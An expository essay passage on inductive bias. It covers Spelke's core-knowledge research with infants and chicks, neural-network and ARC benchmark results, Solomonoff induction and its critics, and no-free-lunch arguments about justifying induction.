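If animals with varied lives tend to perceive the world accurately, people, monkeys and birds might start life with some of the same assumptions about it. The American psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has collected evidence for this since the 1980s. In *Core knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) propose that the human mind has a small number of separate innate systems, which they call core knowledge, rather than a single general-purpose learner or hundreds of special-purpose devices. Each system has its own principles and fails in characteristic ways that help researchers recognise it at other ages and in other species.

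| System | What young infants expect or can do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Objects move as connected wholes, follow unbroken paths and affect each other only on contact | Infants track only about three objects at a time |
| Agents | Agents pursue goals and do so efficiently | Newborns are as attentive to the movements of a hen as to those of a person |
| Number | Infants compare, add and subtract approximate quantities | At six months, infants need a ratio of about 2 to 1 to tell two quantities apart |
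| Space | Places have fixed distances and directions from the surfaces around them | Disoriented toddlers ignore coloured walls and other landmarks |
| Social partners | People who imitate or comfort each other have a social bond | Young infants don't see an action on an object as social |

In 2007 the social system was only a candidate, and the evidence for it concerned group membership. For example, six-month-olds looked longer at a woman who had spoken to them in their native language than at one who had spoken a foreign language. Spelke's 2022 book, summarised in *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024), presents this system as knowledge of people who share experiences and form lasting relationships. The book also adds a sixth system, for the shapes that distinguish kinds of things, such as trees.

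A core system works as a prior. Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum compare the core system for objects to the physics engine of a video game, a program that takes the positions and motions of objects and computes where they will be a moment later. An infant with such a model could run it forwards to predict where a hidden ball will reappear, or run it backwards, by Bayesian inference, to work out properties it can't see directly, such as weight.

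### Experiments with infants

Most of the evidence comes from how long infants look at things. Researchers show an infant the same event repeatedly until its interest declines, then show it two new events. If the infant looks longer at one of them, researchers take this as a sign that it noticed a bigger change or was more surprised.

In 1983 Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod with its middle hidden behind a block. They then removed the block and showed either one whole rod or two short pieces separated by a gap. When the original rod was still, the infants looked equally long at both, as if they had no expectation about the hidden part. When its two visible ends moved back and forth together, the infants looked longer at the two pieces, so they had apparently expected a single rod. These infants relied on motion to decide what belongs together, whereas adults also use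 shape and colour.

Older infants make a mistake that fits the same principle. Fei Xu and Susan Carey let ten-month-olds watch a toy duck and a shoe come out alternately from opposite sides of a screen. When the screen was gone, the infants were no more surprised to find one object than two. They had noticed that the duck and the shoe looked different but did not use this to count objects. With two screens separated by a visible gap, infants did expect two objects, because a single object could not have crossed the gap unseen.

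Véronique Izard and colleagues found a sense of number in newborns. While hearing sequences of syllables, the infants looked longer at pictures with as many objects as there were syllables. They did so when the numbers compared were 4 and 12, but not when they were 4 and 8. The ratio people need to tell two numbers apart falls from 2 at six months to between 1.15 and 1.3 in adults.

Some of the experiments on agents tested infants too young to reach for things themselves. Shari Liu and colleagues showed three-month-olds a person reaching over a barrier to touch an object, which then lit up. After the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer if the person still reached in the same roundabout way. The effect disappeared when the object lit up before the hand touched it, which suggests that infants expect people to act efficiently when their actions cause something to happen.

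### Newly hatched chicks

A four-month-old infant has been awake for more than a thousand hours, so success at that age does not prove that an expectation is innate. Chicks allow a stricter test because researchers can control everything the birds see from hatching. Chicks also imprint on, or become attached to, the first conspicuous object they see, so their preferences reveal what they recognise.

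In 1995 Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara raised chicks with a cardboard triangle partly covered by a bar. The chicks later preferred a complete triangle to one with a gap where the bar had been. Like the infants with the moving rod, the chicks seem to have filled in the hidden part, though they had never before seen one object pass behind another.

In a 2024 study, Justin Wood, Ullman, Spelke and others went further by putting chicks in a virtual world where objects teleported whenever they were out of sight. After seeing thousands of these events and not one normal disappearance, the chicks still searched as if objects stay on continuous paths, just like chicks from a normal virtual world. Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk had found something similar in the 1950s with kittens raised in the dark. They put the kittens on a platform between a shallow drop and an apparently deep one, with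 strong glass over both. At first the kittens walked onto both sides without harm. As their sight improved, they began to avoid the deep side, although they had only ever been safe there.

These animals kept an expectation that their own data contradicted. A prior this resistant to evidence saves time in the world their ancestors lived in, but makes them less accurate in the artificial world of the laboratory. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that such a prior must reduce accuracy in some environments.

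### Objections

A large replication failed to reproduce the finding that young infants prefer helpful characters. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom let infants watch one character help a climber up a hill and another push it down. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds then reached for the helper. When 37 laboratories repeated the experiment in a study led by Kelsey Lucca, 49% of infants chose the helper, which is no better than chance. Spelke had already doubted that the original result showed a social preference, since an infant might touch the helper out of curiosity about a character that made something happen. Imitation by newborns is also in dispute. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants repeatedly in their first nine weeks and found no evidence of imitation, though Spelke considers it reproducible for mouth movements.

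Other critics object to using looking time as a measure. In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman let five-month-olds watch a screen swing through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The researchers then put a box in its path. The infants looked longer when the screen made its full swing, apparently through the box, than when it stopped against the box. But they had already seen the full swing many times, and infants who have not finished taking in an event often prefer to see it again. Richard Bogartz and colleagues reran the experiment in 2000 with groups of infants who had become used to different events, and concluded that familiarity and novelty explained the results without any belief about hidden boxes. This is a serious problem for that experiment but matters less for the theory as a whole, because reaching, head movements and the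 choices of chicks give similar results.

Experience may also contribute more than the word "innate" suggests. Alan Slater and colleagues found in 1990 that newborns, unlike four-month-olds, react to the moving rod as if they had seen two pieces. Later work found that newborns do see one rod if it moves in rapid jumps, which suits the immature parts of the brain they rely on. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, complain that Spelke treats core knowledge as a product of evolution without explaining how it develops in the individual. She does suggest a mechanism. Before a mouse opens its eyes, its retinas produce waves of activity that resemble what it will see when it walks forwards, and similar activity might simulate moving objects. If so, the brain would learn about objects before birth from practice data that it generates itself, and the innate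 part would be the generator. (The genomic bottleneck leaves room for a compact rule of that sort.)

### Can a general learner acquire the same expectations?

Neural networks allow a direct test of how much experience could teach. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, compared them with chicks that Justin Wood had hatched in darkness and raised alone. For a week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual one that turned through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, the chicks could tell this object from an unfamiliar one in eleven new ranges of viewpoint, even though changing the viewpoint could alter the image more than changing the object did.

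Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine and recorded 80,000 images from a virtual animal's viewpoint. They used these to train vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. These networks have no built-in assumption that neighbouring patches belong together. The training pushed each network to give similar internal codes to images less than 300 milliseconds apart. The researchers then added a simple classifier and trained it on labelled images from eleven of the twelve viewpoint ranges. The networks did at least as well as the chicks on the twelfth. They also matched the chicks when the labelled images came from a single range.

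The networks and the chicks also had roughly comparable amounts of training, though the amount is hard to count. The images amount to little more than two hours of video, but the networks went through them a hundred times, for a total of eight million presentations. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn animal takes in about 430,000 images on its first day, or about three million in a week. A bigger difference is that the networks were trained with labels, which chicks don't receive, though a version trained without any labels scored above chance.

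Pandey and colleagues conclude that a generic learner with no built-in knowledge of objects or space is enough for this task. But their training method assumes that things seen in quick succession are usually the same thing. In a world where objects changed identity ten times a second, this method would teach the network to confuse different objects. Chicks seem to rely on the same regularity, since Samantha and Justin Wood found in 2018 that chicks need to see objects move smoothly to learn to recognise them from new angles. Convolutional networks, which assume that neighbouring pixels are related, scored 7.3% higher than the best transformers. So a weak assumption about time was enough, and an additional one about space probably helped.

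Networks trained on recordings of a child's experience give similar results. Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake (2024) used 200 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at intervals over two years. Their best networks reached about 70% of the performance of a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, though they were worse at picking out whole objects. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of such video together with the speech the child heard. Their network learned to match words to pictures, choosing the right one of four 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Both results come from a small fraction of what a child sees and hears, so they are evidence that ordinary experience is rich enough to teach much about objects and words without specialised innate knowledge. They are weaker evidence about the first months of life,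 because the recordings begin at about six months, when infants already have most of the expectations in dispute.

Quentin Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested those expectations in a network trained to predict hidden parts of ordinary videos. They showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, such as a ball that vanishes behind a screen, and counted whichever clip it predicted worse as its choice for the impossible one. It chose correctly 98% of the time on one standard set of tests. A version trained on only a week of video, far less than a four-month-old has seen, still did better than chance. Networks that predicted the exact pixels stayed close to chance, whereas the successful network predicted an internal summary of the hidden part, which let it ignore unpredictable detail. It did less well when objects interacted, as in collisions.

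Luis Piloto and colleagues had found earlier, in 2022, that a network could learn such expectations from 28 hours of video only if the researchers divided each scene into objects for it. Garrido's result shows that a suitable learning goal can replace that help, at least in simple scenes. On IntPhys 2, a harder set of tests from 2025 with more varied and realistic scenes, most models of the time scored near chance, while people were almost always right.

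None of this shows how infants or chicks acquire their expectations, since two learners can reach the same expectation by different routes. The teleporting objects may help tell the routes apart, because a network trained only on scenes in which hidden objects teleport would presumably come to expect teleportation, whereas the chicks did not.

### A test built on core knowledge

The software engineer François Chollet based a test for machines on core knowledge in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He cited the no-free-lunch theorem as a reason to think that no intelligence is universal, and defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its priors and experience. On this definition, a fair comparison between a person and a machine has to control for what each starts with. Chollet therefore designed puzzles that require only priors all people share. These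 priors concern objects, goals, counting and basic geometry, and exclude language and anything else people learn from their culture.

The result was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A rule might be that each shape slides until it touches another, which is easy to find for someone who already sees patches of colour as solid objects. For a learner without that prior, countless other rules fit the examples equally well.

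Machines failed at these puzzles for years but can now solve most of them. On the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1, GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% in December 2024, and GPT-5.2 Pro passed 90% a year later. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of this year's contest, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on its hidden puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous winner. Contest entries must run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, in which a general language model writes and tests small programs that transform the grids.

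ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, with no rules and no stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need on their first attempt. The best verified score of a leading model was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when it could also keep its earlier reasoning. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% when it could keep its reasoning, while Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard set-up with 81.2%. Faisal reports that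 ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

These scores show that machines can now use the priors Chollet listed, but not where the machines got them. The large models have trained on enormous amounts of text and images made by people, who have core knowledge, so smaller systems are more informative about the source. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver with no neural network, which searches for short programs using hand-built detectors for core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing for each. A network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on that contest's public leaderboard.

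In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained another small transformer from scratch on only about a thousand puzzles. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% of the ARC-AGI-2 ones. Vakde points out that the training puzzles contain every concept the test puzzles need, so the network could learn its priors from them. Hand-built core knowledge is apparently not necessary for these puzzles, although the network did start with some prior information about space, because Vakde designed it to encode where each cell lies in the grid.

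### In what sense universal

Core knowledge may well be universal among people. Spelke and Kinzler cite studies of two remote Amazonian groups. The Pirahã, whose language reportedly has no number words beyond "two", track small sets of objects with the same limit as other people. The Mundurukú have no words for exact numbers above three, yet they compare large quantities as accurately as educated adults in France. Many animals also share parts of core knowledge, and Spelke uses this to explain why it is so abstract. A system inherited from a distant ancestor has to work for descendants in forests, deserts and seas, so it can contain only what those places have in common.

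Core knowledge is suited to any habitable environment, as Spelke claims, but such environments present far fewer than all possible problems. Spelke and Kinzler say that its principles are true "at the scales at which humans and other animals perceive and act". At the smallest and largest scales known to physics, objects are neither cohesive nor continuous, and space is not Euclidean. The principles also have exceptions at everyday scales. A pile of sand does not move as a connected whole, and Spelke (2013) notes that young infants have no consistent expectations about sand piles or shadows. Sound waves pass through each other, and money reaches a bank account without travelling along a path.

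Even in familiar surroundings, a core system can discard useful information. Disoriented rats in a rectangular room search for hidden food using the lengths and directions of the walls, and ignore that one wall is white and the others black. Opposite corners of a rectangle have the same geometry, so the rats pick the wrong one about half the time, even though the white wall would show them which corner is right. Toddlers do the same. The bias presumably helps outdoors, where the shape of the land changes less than its colours do.

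ARC has the same limit. If someone scrambled the cells of every grid in one fixed way, like the pixels in the earlier camera example, people would be unable to solve most of the puzzles.

People can learn theories that core knowledge cannot represent, such as quantum mechanics. They seem to do this by adding explicit concepts and mathematics, while the core systems stay the same. Adults can follow three or four moving objects at once, about as many as infants can, and they lose track when the items stop behaving like solid, connected things.

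## A preference for short programs as a universal bias

Core knowledge suits the places where animals live, but people had to go beyond it to find theories such as quantum mechanics. A bias that was good everywhere would have to allow for any pattern a learner might meet. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction is the best-known attempt at such a bias. It assigns some probability to every pattern that a computer program can describe, and more to patterns with shorter programs.

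### The mixture of all programs

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits, one at a time. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that one can rewrite other learning problems in this form. For example, a shopper could encode each mango's colour and softness as bits, add a 1 if it tasted good or a 0 if it didn't, and try to predict only that last bit.

The learner first lists every program that gives a probability for the next bit after any sequence of earlier bits. It gives each program a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. If no program is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1, and each is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for every bit. The learner then predicts with the weighted average of all the programs' probabilities. After each new bit, it multiplies every program's weight by the probability that program gave to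 the bit.

Suppose 1 stands for a green emerald and 0 for a blue one, and the list contains only three programs. The second is a version of Goodman's "grue". The lengths are invented.

| Program | Length | Starting weight | Weight after three green emeralds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always green | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Green three times, then always blue | 8 bits | 1/256 | 1/256 |
| Green or blue with equal probability | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1/32 |

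The first two programs fit the data equally well, so the data do not change their relative weights. The third loses half its weight with each emerald. For the fourth emerald, the mixture gives green a probability of 36/41, or 88%.

The real list is infinite. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use an equivalent definition with programs that simply print bits. The probability of a sequence *x* is then

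*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^−|*p*|,

where the sum runs over the programs *p* whose output begins with *x*, and |*p*| is the length of *p*. This is the chance that a computer running a random program will print *x* first.

### The bound on regret

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a very short proof of the main result about this mixture. The proof uses log loss, under which a predictor that assigns probability *q* to the bit that occurs loses log₂(1/*q*) bits. A predictor that is certain and right loses nothing, and one that assigns probability 1/2 to each possible bit loses one bit. Over a sequence *x*, the probabilities multiply and the losses add, so the total loss is log₂(1/ν(*x*)), where ν(*x*) is the probability that the predictor ν assigns to *x*.

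The mixture's probability ξ(*x*) is a sum with one term for each program, and no term is negative. It is therefore at least as large as the term for any single program ν of length ℓ:

ξ(*x*) ≥ 2^−ℓ ν(*x*).

Taking logarithms gives

log₂(1/ξ(*x*)) − log₂(1/ν(*x*)) ≤ ℓ.

The left-hand side is the mixture's regret, which is its loss minus a rival program's loss on the same data. This regret never exceeds the rival program's length in bits. Against a 1,000-bit program, the mixture loses at most 1,000 bits more over a million predictions, or an average of 0.001 bit per prediction. Over the first thousand predictions, the same bound allows an average of one extra bit per prediction. Guessing by coin toss loses one bit per prediction, so the bound guarantees nothing useful that early.

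The bound also limits the number of mistakes. Suppose a program of ℓ bits predicts a sequence perfectly. Whenever the mixture gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most ℓ times. If the sequence is partly random, even a predictor that knows the true probabilities will make some errors. Leike and Hutter report that the mixture's expected number of extra errors grows only as the square root of the number of errors that predictor makes.

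None of this requires any assumption about where the sequence comes from. It is still consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, because the mixture, like every other predictor, is wrong half the time when averaged over all sequences. For nearly all long sequences, no short program does noticeably better than a coin, so the bound is true but useless. Under log loss, though, the preference for short programs adds little loss when it is mistaken. The coin-tossing program in the table is two bits long, so that mixture's total loss can never exceed a coin-tosser's by more than two bits, and on an orderly sequence its advantage can grow without limit.

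### From sequences to unseen inputs

The no-free-lunch theorems for learning concern a learner that gets no feedback after training. The bound on regret doesn't show when the mistakes will occur, so Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, proved separate results for this case. Like earlier critics, they reject the theorems' uniform average and replace it with Solomonoff's distribution over target functions.

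Their first result is that some learner then has an expected off-training-set error below one half, if there are enough inputs. Suppose a shopper has tasted all but three kinds of mango, and every one was good. As in the earlier example, eight functions fit. Under Solomonoff's distribution, the function "always good" keeps at least a fixed probability however many kinds there are. Each of the other seven also needs its exceptions specified, and its probability shrinks towards zero as the number of kinds grows. The shopper therefore does better than chance by predicting "good" in this case, and she can avoid doing worse than chance in other cases. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak", because it does not show how much she gains.

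Their second result concerns a learner that always chooses the simplest function consistent with its training examples. If the examples are a small random part of a large and simply described set of inputs, its error rate on the rest is at most roughly

2 × (complexity of the target function in bits) / (number of training examples).

For a 500-bit target and 100,000 examples, that is 1%, plus an allowance for constants, which Lattimore and Hutter estimate at 100 to 500 bits each.

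A learner that prefers simple functions can choose the wrong one if its examples aren't selected at random. Suppose the inputs are the sixteen four-bit strings and each label is the string's first bit. A learner that sees only the eight strings beginning with 0 will find that every label is 0. The simplest function that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight strings. If a coin toss decides whether each string is shown, the learner will probably find the right rule.

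Lattimore and Hutter call this bias universal because it doesn't favour one style of structured problem over another. It neglects problems without structure, which are the great majority, but Lattimore and Hutter consider those no more interesting than predicting coin tosses. Their theorem shows what a learner can achieve if the target has a short description, but whether real targets have one is an empirical question.

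### A smaller gain in search

The advantage is harder to obtain for search. Streeter showed in 2003, under technical conditions, that search methods no longer perform equally well on average when functions with shorter programs are more probable. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, proved this result for every sufficiently large set of candidates.

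Their argument applies to the earlier example of a million stalls with a single cheap one. The price list on which the first stall is cheap has a short program, whose length doesn't depend on the number of stalls. For at least one other stall, the program needs about 19 bits to specify which stall is cheap. The two lists are shuffled versions of each other but have different probabilities, so by Igel and Toussaint's theorem the methods cannot all perform equally well. Everitt and colleagues proved that methods also differ in the average number of visits they need to find the best candidate.

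They then proved that this number still grows in proportion to the number of candidates, whatever the method. All the lists with one cheap stall have short descriptions, so Solomonoff's distribution gives at least a fixed share *c* of the probability to the problem of one cheap stall in a random place, however many stalls there are. As no method can beat (|X| + 1)/2 visits on that problem, where |X| is the number of stalls, the overall average is at least

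*c* · (|X| + 1)/2.

If *c* were one in a thousand, the average would be at least 500 visits for a million stalls and 500,000 for a billion.

The real constant may be far smaller. In a related theorem, it is about 2^−100 for a search method with a 100-bit description, so the lower bound stays below one visit until there are about 10³⁰ candidates. Everitt and colleagues therefore warn against pessimism, since the theorems allow large differences between methods, though they do confirm that a simple function can be hard to search.

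### The choice of language

Program lengths depend on the programming language. In a language where the first two programs in the emerald table swapped lengths, the mixture would give green a probability of 12% instead of 88%.

The usual defence is the invariance theorem, which formalises the earlier point that a translator limits how much a string's complexity can differ between two languages. By the same reasoning, the total losses of the two mixtures differ by at most a constant on any sequence. *Realism about the external world* (2026) therefore counts a result as a prediction only if it holds in every language. One such result is that the probability that the next emerald is green approaches 1 as we observe more green emeralds and no blue ones.

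That result holds in the limit and doesn't determine the prediction after any particular number of emeralds. Sterkenburg points out that the order of choices matters. If we fix two languages first, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks to zero as the sequence gets longer, but for a sequence fixed in advance, we can choose languages that make the difference as large as we like.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how easy it is to build in a prejudice. If ξ is a universal mixture and ρ is any computable predictor, then

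ξ′ = 0.001 ξ + 0.999 ρ

is a universal mixture too. Let ρ predict a thousand green emeralds and only blue ones after that. After a thousand green emeralds, ξ′ gives blue a probability of at least 99.9%. If the next emerald is green, ρ drops out and ξ′ predicts exactly as ξ does from then on. Its total loss is never more than about ten bits above that of ξ, so all the theorems still hold, although it was almost certain of the wrong colour.

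A language's designer can likewise give short codes to any finite set of hypotheses, in any order. Adding ten 1s to the front of every existing program makes each one ten bits longer and frees nearly all the short codes for the chosen hypotheses. A learner with a billion observations can overcome a bias of a few thousand bits towards the wrong hypotheses, but a learner with only five observations can't.

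The problem is worse for a learner that chooses its own data. AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, uses a mixture of this kind to choose actions that bring reward. Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior under which any departure from a given rule of behaviour almost certainly leads to zero reward forever. The agent then follows the rule as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so, and never gathers the evidence that would correct the prior. For instance, it could keep predicting only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no invariance theorem.

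An agreed "natural" language would remove the difficulty, but nobody has found one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the ranking he wanted doesn't exist. Another proposal is to allow only languages with a short translator to some reference language, but then someone has to choose the reference. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that any class of machines well suited to induction would have to exclude machines that assign arbitrary weights.

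Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains the mixture's success. Any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some code, as Goodman's problem already suggested. The proof of the bound requires only that each program have some positive weight *w*, and the regret is then at most log₂(1/*w*). Program length is just one way to assign the weights. Because infinitely many weights must add up to at most 1, very long programs must eventually get very small weights, so some preference for brevity is unavoidable. But one can still rank the first billion programs in any order.

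### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a different objection in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to create a formal logic of induction. He showed that no computable method of prediction can succeed on every computable sequence.

The proof constructs a sequence that defeats a given predictor. Each bit is 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. Since the predictor is computable, so is the sequence, and some program predicts it perfectly. But the predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step, and its regret relative to that program grows without limit.

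Laplace's rule of succession is easy to defeat by always making the next bit the one it considers less probable, or 1 if there is a tie. After *n* bits of which *s* were 1s, the rule gives the next 1 a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 1. The probability rises to 2/3, so the second bit is 0, which brings it back to 1/2. The resulting sequence simply alternates between 1 and 0, so it is easy to predict. One could add a program for alternating bits to the predictor, but the same construction would then produce a new sequence that defeats the improved version.

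Solomonoff's mixture succeeds on every computable sequence, so it cannot be computable. The obstacle is that there is no general way to tell whether a program that has printed nothing for a long time will ever print another bit. Running all programs in parallel and adding each one's weight when it prints *x* gives an estimate of *M*(*x*) that only rises. But a prediction is the ratio of two such estimates, and that ratio can rise or fall. Leike and Hutter compare this to an algorithm that can be stopped at any time for a provisional answer, which eventually becomes accurate, although the user never knows when.

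### Versions with a time limit

Limiting the mixture to programs up to some length, and stopping each one after a fixed time, makes it computable. The regret bound still holds for every program in this smaller mixture, because the proof requires only that the program be included. The bound no longer covers the programs left out, and Putnam's construction produces a computable sequence that the mixture fails to predict.

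It may also be impossibly slow. There are more than 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits. A pseudorandom number generator with a secret 128-bit seed illustrates the trade-off. If a mixture includes the generator with every possible seed, it loses at most 128 bits plus the length of the generator's code, and then predicts the output almost perfectly. But calculating its predictions directly means running the generator on up to 2¹²⁸ seeds. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a general trade-off between the computing time a predictor needs and the amount of data it needs. (The section on learning a bias from many tasks covers networks trained to imitate Solomonoff induction.)

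### A disputed ideal

Defenders of Solomonoff induction treat it as a "gold standard" that practical methods can approach. Rathmanner and Hutter wrote in 2011 that one can argue it has solved the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. In a March 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg rejects this and concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. Such a method should be able to match every computable predictor and be computable itself, and Putnam's argument shows that no method meets both conditions.

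Sterkenburg does not think approximation rescues Solomonoff induction as an ideal. With a suitable language and time limit, any computable method counts as an approximation to it, so describing machine learning as progress towards it is empty. Every approximation also lacks the one property that made the ideal attractive, its success on all computable sequences. He cites a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth posed in 2023. Defenders answer the objection that Solomonoff induction is uncomputable by pointing to approximations, and the objection that it depends on the choice of language by pointing to agreement in the long run, but two approximations need not agree in the long run. Sterkenburg advises studying the particular bias of each real learner and the kinds of data it suits.

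Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on the language and that Putnam's argument applies to every computable predictor. They defend the mixture as an ideal for a learner with unlimited computing time, and as a standard for measuring real systems. They claim only that no realistic alternative can predict much better, not that the mixture's predictions must be accurate. To make the choice of language less arbitrary, they propose measuring program length relative to all the information a learner already has. The next section covers this version.

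## Attempts to justify a bias without assuming an orderly world

People usually defend a bias, including the bias towards short programs, by pointing to its record, but Hume asked why past cases should be a guide to new ones. Several researchers have tried to answer him without assuming that the world is orderly. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) distinguishes showing that a method is reliable, meaning that it predicts better than chance by some margin, from showing that it is optimal, meaning only that no alternative does better. An optimal method may therefore still be "the best of a bad lot".

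### The regress

Choosing a bias because it worked on earlier problems is itself a kind of learning, with whole problems as its examples. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the no-free-lunch theorem therefore applies to it too. Suppose a learner faces *N* problems in a row, each with *n* inputs and *k* labels, and so kⁿ possible target functions. Even if the learner sees the complete target functions of the first *m* problems, k^((*N*−*m*)*n*) series of target functions remain possible, and each of the kⁿ functions comes next in exactly k^((*N*−*m*−1)*n*) of them.

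The proof starts by numbering the target functions from 0 to kⁿ − 1. The whole series is then a single function from each problem's position to the number of its target function. Predicting the next problem from the earlier ones is an ordinary learning task with *N* inputs and kⁿ labels, so the usual no-free-lunch counting argument applies.

For example, suppose a shopper judges fruit by two yes-or-no features, which allows 16 possible rules for each kind of fruit. She has learned the full rules for mangoes, peaches and plums, and the soft ones were good in all three cases. She has not yet tried pears or figs. There are 16² = 256 possible pairs of rules for them, and each of the 16 rules holds for pears in exactly 16 of those pairs. If all pairs are equally likely, she can't use what she learned about the first three fruits to predict the rule for pears.

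An appeal to a method's track record could also be used to justify counter-induction, the policy of expecting patterns to reverse. Schurz repeats the philosopher Wesley Salmon's 1957 argument that counter-induction has failed so far, so by its own rule it will succeed from now on. Ebtekar and colleagues raise the same difficulty for researchers who answer the no-free-lunch theorems by pointing to the simple structure that real data sets have shared so far.

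### No best predictor

The shopper's experience is useless only if all pairs of rules are equally likely. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) proves limits on learning that don't depend on any assumption about how likely each rule is. In the simplest case, a predictor guesses each bit of an infinite sequence after seeing the earlier ones, and it succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on.

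Every predictor succeeds on only countably many sequences, meaning that they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and fails on uncountably many. Once a successful predictor has stopped making errors, the rest of the sequence is exactly what it would have produced by treating its own guesses as data. Each finite beginning therefore determines one sequence on which the predictor succeeds, and there are only countably many finite beginnings.

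Each predictor also has what Belot calls an evil twin, which always predicts the opposite and succeeds on an entirely different set of sequences. Any predictor can also be improved on. Given a sequence on which it fails, we can build a new predictor that switches after every error between following the old predictor and predicting the terms of that sequence. The new predictor succeeds wherever the old one did, and on the added sequence too, because it stops switching once the source it is following makes no more errors. So some predictors are better than others, contrary to the slogan that all learners are equal, but no predictor is best.

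A weaker standard of success requires only that the share of errors shrink to zero. Each predictor then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but Belot shows that these are still rare in a sense he explains with a game. Two players take turns adding blocks of bits to a sequence, and one wants the predictor to succeed while the other wants it to fail. The player who wants it to fail can always win. If the sequence is 100 bits long, she adds 100 bits that the predictor gets wrong, which brings the error rate to at least one half. She doubles the sequence in the same way on every turn, so the error rate never settles towards zero.

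Sequences that are rare among all possible sequences may still be common in the world. There are only countably many computable sequences, and Belot's construction gives a noncomputable predictor that succeeds on all of them. His results rule out a method that works everywhere, but they leave open whether some method suits this world, and whether some method never does much worse than the alternatives people have.

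### Guarantees within a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond to the theorems by arguing that many standard methods need a model, which is a set of candidate rules that the user supplies, as well as data. This fits a point they take from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Although every inductive inference needs some assumption, there need not be one assumption, such as the uniformity of nature, that they all need. For example, a shopper predicting how mangoes taste needs an assumption about mangoes.

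The most common method of this kind picks the rule in the model that made the fewest errors on the training examples. If the model *F* contains |*F*| rules and there are *n* examples, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best rule in the model by at most

√(ln |*F*| / (2*n*)).

With 1,000 rules and 5,000 examples, that is 2.6 percentage points, and with a million rules it is only 3.7. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the most errors, comes just as close to the *worst* rule in the model. A similar bound separates cross-validation from anti-cross-validation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call it "an aberration" to say that a method that finds the best available rule is no more justified than one that finds the worst.

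Yet by Wolpert's theorem, the two methods tie on average. Both results are true because, if all labellings are equally likely, nearly every rule is wrong about half the time. The best and worst rules in the model are then almost equally bad, so it hardly matters which one a method finds. Wolpert's exclusion of the training inputs from the score does not explain the apparent conflict, because with 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely and fewer than a million examples, it changes the expected error rate by less than about one in a million.

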